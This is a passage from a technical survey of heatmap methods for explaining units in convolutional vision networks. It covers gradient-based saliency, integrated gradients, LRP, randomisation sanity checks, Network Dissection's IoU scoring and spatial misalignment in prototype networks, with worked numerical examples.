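The plain gradient blocks the backward signal at any ReLU that was off in the forward pass, because its slope there is zero. The deconvolutional network, which Zeiler and Fergus used to trace activations back to the pixels, ignores whether the ReLU was on and drops negative signals. Guided backpropagation blocks the signal in both cases, so it follows only active paths and discards inhibitory signals at every layer. At a max-pooling layer, all three methods usually send the signal to the position that had the largest value in the forward pass. The network has to record these positions, which are called pooling switches.

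### Sharing out the activation

Other methods aim to divide the activation among the pixels. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, giving xᵢ × ∂a/∂xᵢ. A pixel with value zero always scores zero, even if the unit depends on that pixel being dark.

Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline image x̄ that stands for the absence of evidence, often a black one. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

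IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂a(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores add up to a(x) − a(x̄), a property called completeness. In practice, one approximates the integral with a sum over perhaps 100 steps, each of which takes one backward pass.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the unit's activation as its relevance and hands this amount down layer by layer. A neuron with relevance s gives its input i the share

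sᵢ = s × wᵢxᵢ / Σₖ wₖxₖ,

where w are the weights and x the inputs. Each neuron below adds up the shares it receives. Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged, but a neuron that was off has an output of zero and so receives nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that in ReLU networks without biases, a standard version of LRP gives the same map as gradient times input. Other versions give positive weights extra influence, or divide relevance differently at pooling layers.

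### The two-patch units again

The three units from the discrepancy-map example had a left patch with strength L = 1 and a right patch with strength R = 0.9. The table gives the left patch's score first, then the right's. The baseline is zero, and for guided backpropagation each strength is the output of a ReLU.

| Method | max(L, R) | max(0, L + R − 1) | max(0, L − 0.5R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
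| Fall when each patch is covered | 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.55, −0.45 |
| Plain gradient | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, −0.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1, 0 | 1, 0.9 | 1, −0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 1, 0 | 0.47, 0.43 | 1, −0.45 |

For the conjunction unit, integrated gradients raises both strengths from zero together. The unit stays off until L + R reaches 1, 53 per cent of the way along, and then has a slope of 1 for each patch. The left patch therefore gets 1 × 0.47 and the right patch 0.9 × 0.47, or 0.43, which add up to the activation of 0.9. LRP gives the same result if its denominator leaves out the bias of −1, as in the formula above. Gradient times input gives a total of 1.9 because it applies the slope at the end of the path to the whole path, including the stretch where the unit was off.

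None of these scores predicts how much covering a patch lowers the unit's activation. Covering either patch of the conjunction unit lowers its activation by the full 0.9, about twice what integrated gradients assigns to that patch. For the maximum unit, every method gives the left patch the full score of 1, but covering it lowers the activation by only 0.1.

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to the current image. This effect can be zero even where removing part of the image has a large effect. For example, a unit with activation min(1, L + R) levels off at 1. With the same two patches, its gradient is zero for both, although covering both would remove the whole activation. Integrated gradients gives them 0.53 and 0.47 because its path includes the stretch where the activation is still rising.

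The choice of LRP rule also changes the result. For the inhibited unit, the basic rule gives 1 and −0.45. A version that doubles the positive weights gives 0.71 and −0.16, which still add up to 0.55 but make the inhibition look much weaker. At the maximum unit, giving all the relevance to the winner puts only one patch on the map. Dividing it in proportion to squared strengths would credit the left patch with 0.55 and the right with 0.45, so both would appear.

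### Maps that barely depend on the unit

If a backward map describes one unit, starting from another unit should change it. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on AlexNet. They ran an image through the network once, kept the pooling switches and recorded which ReLUs were on. They then started the backward pass from the most active neuron, from a random other neuron, and from a random positive mixture of all neurons. They did this for hidden neurons in pool5 and for class neurons in the last layer, using the plain gradient, the deconvolutional network and a hybrid close to guided backpropagation. The resulting images barely differed, especially those started from the last layer.

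Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the maps depend mainly on the stored switches and ReLU states, which are the same whichever neuron one selects. The switches and states hold a lot of information about the image. When they trained networks to reconstruct the image from a layer's output, adding the pooling switches gave 36 per cent less error than adding the ReLU states, and adding both gave 46 per cent less.

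The evidence on neuron choice consists of maps for a few photographs, and the similarity between the maps was not measured. Neurons at the same position also have the same theoretical receptive field, so some overlap is inevitable. Even so, the result weakens the common argument that a channel detects dogs because its top-activating images show dogs and its backward maps highlight them. The maps might look the same for a neighbouring channel that responds to something else, because they tend to pick out whatever foreground object the network has processed.

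Mahendran and Vedaldi measured this tendency by using maps from the most active class neuron to outline the main object in 4,276 photographs. The network had been trained to classify fewer than half of the object categories. With AlexNet, outlines from plain gradient maps had an average IoU of 57 per cent with outlines drawn by people, compared with 48 per cent for the deconvolutional network and 46 per cent for a fixed blob in the middle of the picture. Zeiler and Fergus had used the deconvolutional network to conclude that one channel responded to grass, so it would be worth checking this by covering the grass and measuring the channel's activation.

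Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation produces clear pictures. They analysed a small convolutional network with random weights and proved that, with enough filters, its guided map approximates the input image. A random filter is active on a patch only if the two point in broadly the same direction. When all the active filters are averaged, their components in other directions cancel out, leaving a copy of the patch. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals from the layer above, so these copies add up, whereas in the plain gradient positive and negative signals are equally common and the sum is noise.

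On the order of a thousand 3×3 colour filters are enough for a close copy. The effect requires small filters. A network with 70,000 hidden neurons, each connected to the whole image, gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

In a trained network, the convolutional layers filter out some patches, so the recovery is partial. Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. In both a trained and a random VGG-16, the plain gradient changed far more between classes than guided backpropagation or the deconvolutional network did. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

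These experiments used class scores. For hidden units, Nie and colleagues plotted the weights of two random neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. The distributions were nearly identical, so they inferred that guided maps would be almost the same for any neuron in that layer. But neurons with similar weight distributions could still have different maps if their weights are arranged differently over the image. This is also little evidence about convolutional channels.

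The two papers differ on the plain gradient. Mahendran and Vedaldi found it insensitive to the choice of neuron, while Nie and colleagues found it sensitive to the choice of class. Their different measures may explain this, since two noisy maps can look alike because they cover the same object, yet differ at almost every pixel. Anyone mapping a hidden unit can test whether the map is specific to that unit by computing the same kind of map for several other units at the same position. If the maps agree, the highlighted region is not evidence about that unit in particular.

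### Randomisation tests

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. In the parameter test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They used Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to more than 95 per cent accuracy on the shuffled data, which it could reach only by memorising the labels. They compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

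The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, a type of class activation map, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation did not change in the parameter test, however much of the network was randomised. In the label test, its maps still highlighted most of the digit.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signed scores had almost no rank correlation with the originals once the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible through several further stages. This outline comes from the input. If a digit has a background of zeros, multiplying the image by random gradients leaves the background at zero, so the map shows the digit's shape and looks meaningful whatever the network has learned.

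Adebayo and colleagues also showed why an untrained convolutional network can produce maps that resemble the output of an edge detector. In a network with one 3×3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. In a uniform area all nine are in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge some are on and others off, so the gradient changes and the edge shows up in the map.

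All of this concerned class scores. For a hidden unit, the randomisation would have to begin at the unit's own layer, because randomising the weights above it changes neither its activation nor its map. The label test has no direct counterpart for hidden units, because a retrained network's twelfth channel, for example, may not correspond to the original's.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the tests to rank methods. They found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP changed less than gradient methods under randomisation but did clearly better when the researchers covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the class score. They attribute this mismatch to two problems with the parameter test.

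One is that noise scores well. SSIM, a common similarity measure, includes a term that depends on the covariance of the two maps. If both maps have a variance of 1 and small constants are negligible, this term is 0.8 for maps with a covariance of 0.8 and almost zero for unrelated noise. A method that produced random dots would therefore appear highly sensitive to the network's weights, and plain gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise.

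The other problem is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a lake's surface, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, and a correct map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, LRP maps kept many of their features for this reason. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry signals around the randomised layer, and the class scores stayed correlated with the originals.

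This second objection doesn't apply when the whole network is random. Guided backpropagation still fails in that case: Nie and colleagues found that it reproduced fine detail of the image in a fully random VGG-16. Its good results in covering tests are compatible with this failure because, in a photograph with one main object, the patches that pass through the convolutional layers are often the ones that matter for the class. A map of those patches can do well without being specific to the class, but it needs that kind of specificity to distinguish two units in the same layer.

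Researchers still use the parameter test, with modifications. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, reports that Hedström and colleagues (2024) average the results over noisy copies of the input to stabilise the maps. This should reduce the advantage of noisy methods, but it does not address the problem that the lower layers stay intact. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the criticism and uses the test as one diagnostic among others. After the researchers randomised the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16, maps from SplitLRP, a new variant of relevance propagation, still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Given Binder and colleagues' argument, we cannot tell from that figure alone whether SplitLRP ignores the weights or correctly reports what the lower layers respond to.

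*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. Passing should not be required under partial randomisation, because a faithful map should stay the same wherever the network's behaviour does.

### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built two networks that differ only in how they encode brightness. One received handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The other received the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and the researchers adjusted its first-layer biases to cancel the shift:

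b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm, where m is the shift.

Every neuron then has the same activation in both networks, and every gradient is the same.

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input gave different ones. A pixel with value 0.8 and gradient 2 scores 1.6 in the first network, but its value in the second is −0.2, so it scores −0.4 there. The LRP maps changed for the same reason. The integrated gradients maps changed when the baseline was an array of zeros, which is a black image in the first encoding and a white one in the second. They stayed the same when the researchers used a black image as the baseline in both. The researchers then shifted the input by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, again adjusting the biases to match, and the checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients maps with either baseline.

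Kindermans and colleagues tested class outputs, but the algebra also applies to hidden units because the two networks have the same activations from the first layer upwards. The integrated gradients results changed because the method is defined by a difference from a baseline, and the shift altered what the baseline depicts. The researcher has to decide what counts as absence, just as when choosing the fill for an occluder.

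The choice of baseline can reverse which patch scores higher for the same photograph and unit. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives the maximum unit's right-hand patch a score of zero. If the baseline is instead a blurred image that removes all the evidence on the left but leaves a strength of 0.5 on the right, the right-hand patch is stronger for the first 83 per cent of the path. It then scores 0.33, and the left-hand patch scores 0.17.

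### Small changes to the image

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) made changes to images that people couldn't see and that didn't alter the network's predicted class, then compared the saliency maps before and after. They used 512 ImageNet photographs and three methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that uses a reference image. When they moved each pixel up or down at random by 8 brightness levels, less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Deliberately chosen changes altered the maps more. In a photograph of a trailer truck, such changes moved the highlighted region from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods.

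The random-noise result is less serious than it sounds for someone who reads a map by region. A thousand pixels are about 2 per cent of such an image, so even a 20 per cent overlap would be ten times what chance gives. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the maps still measure sensitivity correctly, but the sensitivity itself changes abruptly. In the maximum unit, for example, if the right patch rises from 0.9 to 1.01, the activation rises by only 1 per cent, but the gradient moves entirely from the left patch to the right. Hidden units behind max-pooling layers switch in the same way. The experiments covered only class scores, so they did not measure how often this happens for hidden units.

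SmoothGrad reduces this effect by averaging the maps of many noisy copies of an image. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each strength, the right patch of the maximum unit is stronger in 24 per cent of copies. The averaged gradient is therefore 0.76 on the left and 0.24 on the right, which shows that the two patches are close in strength. SmoothGrad shares other problems with the method it averages, including sensitivity to input shifts.

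### What a complete map cannot establish

A stable map can still mislead a researcher about what the unit would do if the image changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity requires that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

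For example, three units might each depend on a single input x, which has a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. The first computes x, the second computes min(1, 2x), and the third rises as 3x up to x = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − x. All three have an activation of 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1 for each unit. The scores are the same even though, near x = 1, the first unit is rising, the second is flat and the third is falling.

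The theorem extends this to any class of models rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, which covers ordinary ReLU networks. Suppose someone uses the score to decide between two descriptions of how the output behaves near the image, such as rising and falling. Let sensitivity and specificity be the worst-case rates at which they correctly recognise each behaviour. For complete and linear methods,

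specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than tossing a coin. The theorem does not require the output to be a class score, so it applies to a hidden unit if the functions the unit could compute are rich enough.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real networks. To investigate this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested 20 examples per network. They changed one feature at a time, typically by up to 10 per cent of its range, to see whether increasing it raised the output and whether the output responded to it at all. On images, integrated gradients and SHAP answered these questions about as well as guessing, and so did the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. The experiments used network outputs and single pixels, so they are weaker evidence about a map that highlights a whole snout, although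 the theorem also extends to groups of features.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently small change to one input, the plain gradient always distinguishes an output that is sensitive to the change from one that is not. Integrated gradients and SHAP can fail at this because they also depend on the network's behaviour far from the image. For larger changes, the researchers recommend making the change and running the network again, as a discrepancy map does.

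*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that individual scores fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. For the conjunction unit, scores of 0.47 and 0.43 suggest that about half the activation would survive the loss of one patch, when in fact none would. A single score of 0.9 for the pair correctly represents their joint contribution.

### Recent work on hidden features

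Kim and colleagues (2026) evaluated attribution between hidden layers, which few earlier studies had done. They measured how strongly features in one layer influence features in a later one, and compared attribution methods using insertion and deletion tests between the layers. Integrated gradients was the most faithful method in these tests. This is compatible with the impossibility theorems, because deleting a feature moves it all the way to a baseline, while the theorems concern changes near the original input. The result supports using integrated gradients to estimate the effect of removing hidden features, but does not directly test maps that run back to the pixels.

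For pixel maps in convolutional networks, they use a method called Sharing Ratio Decomposition. It takes the vector of all channels at one position and splits it into contributions from positions in the layer below. The share of a contribution c in a vector v is

μ = ⟨c, v⟩ / ‖v‖²,

and the shares add up to one. Repeating this down to the image gives every pixel a score for that position.

The result describes all the channels at that position together, so it may not show what drives a single channel. Suppose two channels have activations of 3 and 4, so v = (3, 4). One lower position contributes (3, 0) and another contributes (0, 4). Their shares are 9/25 and 16/25. The map therefore gives more weight to the second position, even though the first channel's activation comes entirely from the first position.

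## Activation maps: enlarging the grid of a unit's own responses

An activation map is an enlarged copy of the grid of activations that the network has already computed for a unit. Unlike discrepancy maps and saliency maps, it doesn't trace the unit's activation back to the pixels. It takes the least computation of any heatmap for a unit, and researchers usually use it when they have thousands of units to name.

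### From a grid to a highlighted region

Li and colleagues describe a typical method for a channel with a 14×14 grid. They resize the grid and the photograph to a common size, such as 120×120 pixels. They then set the enlarged grid to 1 above a chosen threshold and 0 below it, and multiply the photograph by the result, so that only the part where the channel is active stays visible. They consider discrepancy maps more exact but too slow, whereas a single run of the network gives the grids of all 512 channels in the layer.

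Enlarging the grid means making up values between its positions. Bilinear interpolation, the most common choice, uses weighted averages of the activations at the nearest positions. In AlexNet's conv5 layer, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart in the image. If one position has an activation of 10 and its neighbours have 0, the enlarged map along that position's row falls in a straight line from 10 to 0 over 16 pixels on each side. A threshold of 5 gives a region 16 pixels wide along the row, a threshold of 2 gives about 26 pixels, and a threshold of 8 gives about 6.

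These widths depend on the grid spacing and the threshold, not on how much of the image the unit used, which could be anything up to its theoretical receptive field of 163 pixels. Carmichael and colleagues warn that the smooth, high-resolution result leads non-experts to believe the method has estimated a score for each pixel.

The choice of threshold also affects which images get a highlighted region. If a researcher marks the top 10 per cent of each enlarged map, every image gets one, including images in which the unit barely responds. A single threshold for the whole dataset highlights nothing in those images.

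### The spatial alignment assumption

An activation map shows where in its grid a unit fires. It shows which image regions produced those activations only if each grid position depends mainly on the pixels beneath it.

This assumption has some basis. Convolutions preserve the rough layout of the image, and averaged effective receptive fields are strongest at the centre. But these fields are much wider than a grid cell. Conv4 positions in AlexNet are 16 pixels apart, while their fields had an average width of 60 pixels when measured with discrepancy maps in 2014. A field of that width covers about 14 times the area of a cell.

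The evidence can also lie to one side of the area the map highlights. A 3×3 filter with non-zero weights only in its left column fires one position to the right of whatever it responds to. One position is 16 pixels in AlexNet's later layers, and further layers can add to the shift. Carmichael and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a network swaps the rows and columns of its grid. Later layers could still use all the information, but evidence at the top right of the photograph would light up the bottom left of the map.

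A real neuron described in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) shows a subtler problem. The neuron, from a network trained to classify scenes, fires on grass only when animals are nearby. Its activation map correctly marks the grass where it fires but leaves out the animals, which it also needs in order to fire. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) points out that the assumption that a unit's response at a position reflects the image content there is even weaker in vision transformers, because self-attention mixes information across the whole image.

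### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known use of activation maps, a method for naming units automatically. Its dataset, Broden, combines several labelled image collections and covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. People outlined most of these concepts pixel by pixel, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images.

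For each unit k, the method collects the activations at every position in every image and finds the threshold Tₖ that only the top 0.5 per cent exceed:

P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005.

AlexNet's conv5 grid has 169 positions, so on average 0.85 positions per image pass the threshold. A unit that fires strongly in only one image in ten could pass it at about eight positions in each of those images.

The method then enlarges each grid to the size of the labelled image. Bau and colleagues place each value at the centre of its receptive field. For AlexNet's conv5, this puts the outermost values 17 pixels from the edge of a 227-pixel image. Stretching the 13-by-13 grid evenly over the image would put them about 8 pixels from the edge, an error of 9 pixels.

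Let Mₖ(x) be the region of image x where the enlarged map reaches Tₖ, and L_c(x) the region labelled with concept c. The unit's score for the concept is

IoU = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|,

with both sums over all images that have labels of the same category as c. If the score exceeds 0.04, the method counts the unit as a detector for c. When several concepts pass, the unit gets the one with the highest score.

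An IoU of 0.04 is very little overlap. If the unit's region and the labelled region each contain 1,000 pixels, they exceed it by sharing only 77, since their union then contains 1,923 pixels and 77/1,923 is just over 0.04. More than 92 per cent of the unit's region can therefore lie outside the labelled region.

### Why pooled scores run low

A pooled IoU is much harder to raise than an IoU for one well-chosen photograph. Every image that contains the concept adds its labelled pixels to the union, even if the unit does not respond to that image. A dog-face unit also scores lower when dogs' bodies are visible, because the label covers the whole animal. If faces make up a tenth of the labelled dog pixels, a unit that marked exactly the faces would score 0.1.

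The fixed threshold also makes a unit mark about 0.5 per cent of the dataset's area whatever it responds to, so it cannot fully cover a concept that takes up more than that. The table shows the effect on the score, assuming the unit marks exactly 0.5 per cent of the pixels in the images compared.

| Concept's share of all pixels | Highest possible IoU | IoU if the unit marked pixels at random | Share of the unit's marked pixels that must lie in the concept to reach 0.04 |
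|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.0008 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.0048 | 81% |

A concept such as sky might cover a tenth of all pixels, in which case 0.04 is close to the maximum possible score. For a small object, a unit can pass with only about 5 per cent of its marked pixels on the object. The cut-off is therefore strict for large concepts and lenient for small ones, although in every row it is at least eight times the score of random marking. A unit also has many chances to pass, because the method compares it with all the concepts and keeps the best match.

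Even the units that Bau and colleagues chose as examples for their project page have modest scores. Ten ResNet units labelled as house, dog, train, plant and airplane detectors score between 0.09 and 0.29.

A rotation experiment supports the cut-off better than these examples do. Bau and colleagues took the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on scenes and replaced them with 256 random combinations of the same units. The combinations carry the same information, so a network could classify equally well from them. If almost any combination could reach the 0.04 cut-off, these should have matched about as many distinct concepts as the original units, but they matched 80 per cent fewer.

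Bau and colleagues also report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This is a good reason to trust comparisons between networks, but it helps less with judging a single unit that scores 0.05. Whether even a high-scoring unit should be called a detector is a separate question.

Raters saw 15 images per unit, with the most active patches highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. Among the units that people could interpret, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels at conv5 and 37 per cent at conv1, compared with 91 and 82 per cent of labels written by people. But the raters saw only where each unit fired, so their agreement does not test the spatial alignment assumption. The IoU does not test it either, because the neuron that needs both grass and animals could still score well for "grass".

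The same highlighted patches can also fit different labels. In the longer account by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the algorithm labelled one conv4 unit "crosswalk", while people labelled it "horizontal lines".

The assumption matters more when researchers use these maps to explain a decision. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba multiplied each unit's total activation by its weight for the predicted class, then enlarged the maps of the units with the largest products. In one case, a classifier had labelled a gardening photograph "cutting vegetables", and a unit identified as a table detector was active on the ground. They concluded that the unit had mistaken the ground for a table. They may be right, but the map alone cannot rule out that something next to the marked ground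 activated the unit.

### Masks in later naming systems

Later systems kept the masks but replaced the fixed list of concepts with free-form descriptions. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* presents MILAN, which represents each unit by its top 15 images and marks the regions where the unit's activation exceeds its 99th percentile. People described these regions for about 20,000 units, and a model trained on their descriptions then described units in other networks. One of the model's reported failures was describing the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. For the grass neuron, describing the surroundings would have supplied the missing half of the evidence.

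*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) used activation maps to find features that a classifier relies on but that are not part of the object. The units came from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes to its input. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, workers judged the five units that contributed most, and considered 160 of the 1,160 class-unit pairs spurious. The activation maps served as masks for these features on 52,521 images.

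Singla and Feizi tested these masks by adding noise to the masked regions and measuring the accuracy of ordinary classifiers. For the class "drake", noise in spurious regions lowered accuracy by more than 40 per cent, while noise on the bird itself lowered it by less than 5 per cent. This showed that the classifiers used the spurious regions, but the test did not measure the units whose maps had defined those regions. One map was too coarse to show which feature the unit detected, because it covered both a cougar and some wires. Singla and Feizi settled on the wires only after altering the image to increase the unit's activation.

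Recent systems apply the same procedure to SAE features and ask a vision-language model to name them. *NeuronEye* (2026) shows each feature's top patches with the inactive regions masked. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, object that masking removes too much context. They still blacked out the inactive patches, but also gave the model the question and answer that accompanied each image. When scoring the names with a separate image-text model, they blurred the inactive patches instead, because black masks made the scores unreliable.

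A feature's name can depend on whether a mask hides the inactive regions or a heatmap leaves them visible. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, compared names based on top images with names obtained by steering. To steer, they fed the network a blank image, added the feature's direction to its activations and asked the language model to describe the image. They examined the 300 features for which the two methods' names differed most in how well they matched the active regions. In the InternVL3 model, 42 per cent of these features had a background description from steering but an animal description from heatmaps. With masks instead of heatmaps, the figure was 6 per cent.

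Ferrando and colleagues selected those features for disagreement, so the rates do not apply to features in general. They suggest that the naming model describes the animal, which a heatmap leaves in view, even when the active region is the branch behind it. But hiding the context with a mask made the names less useful for generating images that activate the features of the Gemma 3 model. When Ferrando and colleagues generated images from the names, the generated image activated the feature more than a random photograph in 79 per cent of cases with heatmaps and 72 per cent with masks.

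### Changing only the pixels outside the box

Prototype networks provide a direct test of the spatial alignment assumption. In ProtoPNet, the original design, a convolutional network turns the image into a grid of vectors. The network also learns a set of prototypes, which are vectors taken from parts of training images, such as a bird's head. It compares each prototype with the vector at every grid position, and the similarity is

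sim = log((d + 1)/(d + η)),

where d is the distance between the two vectors and η is a very small number. Each prototype therefore works like a unit with its own activation map. Its highest similarity in the image counts towards the classification, and a box around the brightest part of the enlarged map shows the user which part of the image supposedly matched.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether pixels outside the box affect the match. For each test photograph of a bird, they took the most active prototype and drew the smallest box that contained the top 10 per cent of its enlarged map. They then used projected gradient descent to lower the prototype's activation by changing only the pixels outside the box. At each of 40 steps, the method computed the gradient of the activation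 with respect to those pixels and shifted them in the direction that lowered the activation most. Each step could change a pixel by at most 0.01, and all steps together by at most 0.4.

If the prototype depended only on the pixels in its box, neither its location nor its activation would change. Sacha and colleagues measured the change in location as one minus the IoU of the boxes before and after, and the change in activation as the percentage by which the prototype's highest activation fell. They also tried two changes to training. In the first, they ran each image through the network again with everything outside the active region masked, and added an alignment penalty for any difference between the two activation maps. In the second, random masking, they covered one to six rectangles with noise or grey in half of the training images.

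| Network and training | Change in box location | Fall in activation |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-34 | 24.0% | 23.7% |
| with alignment penalty | 18.3% | 2.9% |
| with random masking | 16.7% | 5.0% |
| with both | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-16 | 17.9% | 7.0% |
| with both | 13.2% | 3.0% |
| TesNet, ResNet-34 | 16.0% | 3.4% |
| with random masking | 9.0% | 0.1% |

For the standard ProtoPNet, changes outside the box removed almost a quarter of the activation on average. The 24 per cent change in the box's location would correspond to a sideways shift of about 14 per cent of its width if every box moved equally and kept its size. It could equally mean that most boxes stayed put and a quarter jumped somewhere else. On photographs of cars, the changes were larger, at 35.3 per cent for location and 28.4 per cent for activation.

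VGG-16 did better than ResNet-34, and Sacha and colleagues attribute this to VGG-16's narrower receptive field. According to Carmichael and colleagues, a position in the last grid of VGG-16 depends on about half of the image on average, while one in ResNet-34 depends on the whole image. The two networks also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of receptive field size.

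Field size does not fully explain the drop, because TesNet, another prototype network, used the same ResNet-34 design as ProtoPNet and its activation fell by only 3.4 per cent. Sacha and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from TesNet's similarity function, which projects the image vector onto the prototype instead of using a distance. ProtoPNet computes similarity as a logarithmic function of distance, which is steep when the match is close. If the distance grows from 0.1 to 0.2, the similarity falls from 2.40 to 1.79, a drop of 25 per cent. Part of ProtoPNet's sensitivity may therefore come from this formula, and an ordinary channel might not react as strongly.

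After training with both changes, activation fell by 1.7 per cent instead of 23.7 per cent, and accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at about 76 per cent. The alignment penalty made training about 40 per cent slower. Some of the improvement may be general resistance to altered images, since random masking trains the network to tolerate noise and grey patches wherever they appear. These changes only help people who train their own network.

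### Painting the exact receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues corrected the map and left the activations alone. They wrote an algorithm that computes the exact receptive field of every grid position. Instead of enlarging the grid, they start from an empty image and give each position's score to all the pixels in its field. Where fields overlap, a pixel keeps the highest score. If R(j) is the field of position j and sⱼ its score, then pixel p gets

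M(p) = max sⱼ over all j for which R(j) contains p.

This map cannot leave out a pixel that influenced the highest-scoring position. But if every position in a network depends on the whole image, the map gives every pixel the same score. To get useful maps, Carmichael and colleagues took the grid from earlier layers, where fields are smaller, which lowered accuracy somewhat. On the bird photographs, accuracy was 75.3 per cent for a version of VGG-13 whose fields covered 10 per cent of the image on average, 79.8 per cent for VGG-16 with fields of 52 per cent, and 81.8 per cent for a ResNeXt network with fields covering the whole image.

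An insertion test compared the exact maps with the enlarged ones. It started from a random image and counted the pixels needed to restore the prototype's original similarity. For a VGG-16 whose receptive fields averaged 16 per cent of the image, this took 7 per cent of the pixels with the exact map and 36 per cent with the enlarged map. For a VGG-19 with receptive fields of 23 per cent, it took 21 per cent with the exact map and almost 100 per cent with the enlarged map.

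The areas under the curves differ much less, at 1.02 against 0.89 for that VGG-16 and 0.94 against 0.80 for the VGG-19. The enlarged maps therefore covered roughly the right region and recovered most of the similarity fairly early, but they ranked some of the remaining important pixels very low.

### How much a worst case proves

One can reply to Sacha and colleagues that adversarial changes are a worst case. Projected gradient descent looks for the most damaging combination of changes, which an ordinary photograph would almost never contain. It can also add up many tiny influences. If the box covers a tenth of a 224×224 image, about 45,000 pixels lie outside it. Suppose changing any one of them has the same tiny effect on the activation. Changes that all push the activation the same way add up to 45,000 times that effect. Changes in random directions mostly cancel and typically add up to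 only √45,000, or about 212, times that effect, so the adversarial result would be more than 200 times the random one.

This objection is a good reason not to read 23.7 per cent as the share of the activation that normally comes from outside the box. But a worst case is still enough to refute the claim that only the pixels in the box matter. Real surroundings also differ from random noise. An animal beside the grass changes thousands of pixels in a coordinated way, and a unit may have learned to respond to that pattern. The insertion test, which used no adversarial changes, also showed that enlarged maps rank some important pixels too low.

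A researcher with an activation map can check the assumption with two more runs of the network, without an adversarial search. In one run, the researcher replaces everything outside the highlighted region with grey or blur, and in the other, only the region itself. As with discrepancy maps, more than one fill is worth trying. For the neuron that needs both grass and animals, the activation would drop sharply in both runs, because the marked grass is necessary but not sufficient.

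## Class activation maps and what they say about single units

A class activation map (CAM) shows which positions raise a network's score for a class, such as "terrier". It uses the same grids of activations as the maps in the previous section, but combines the grids of all the channels in a layer. CAMs and their successor, Grad-CAM, are among the most widely used heatmaps for convolutional networks. Their standard forms explain a class score, so they need some changes to explain a single unit.

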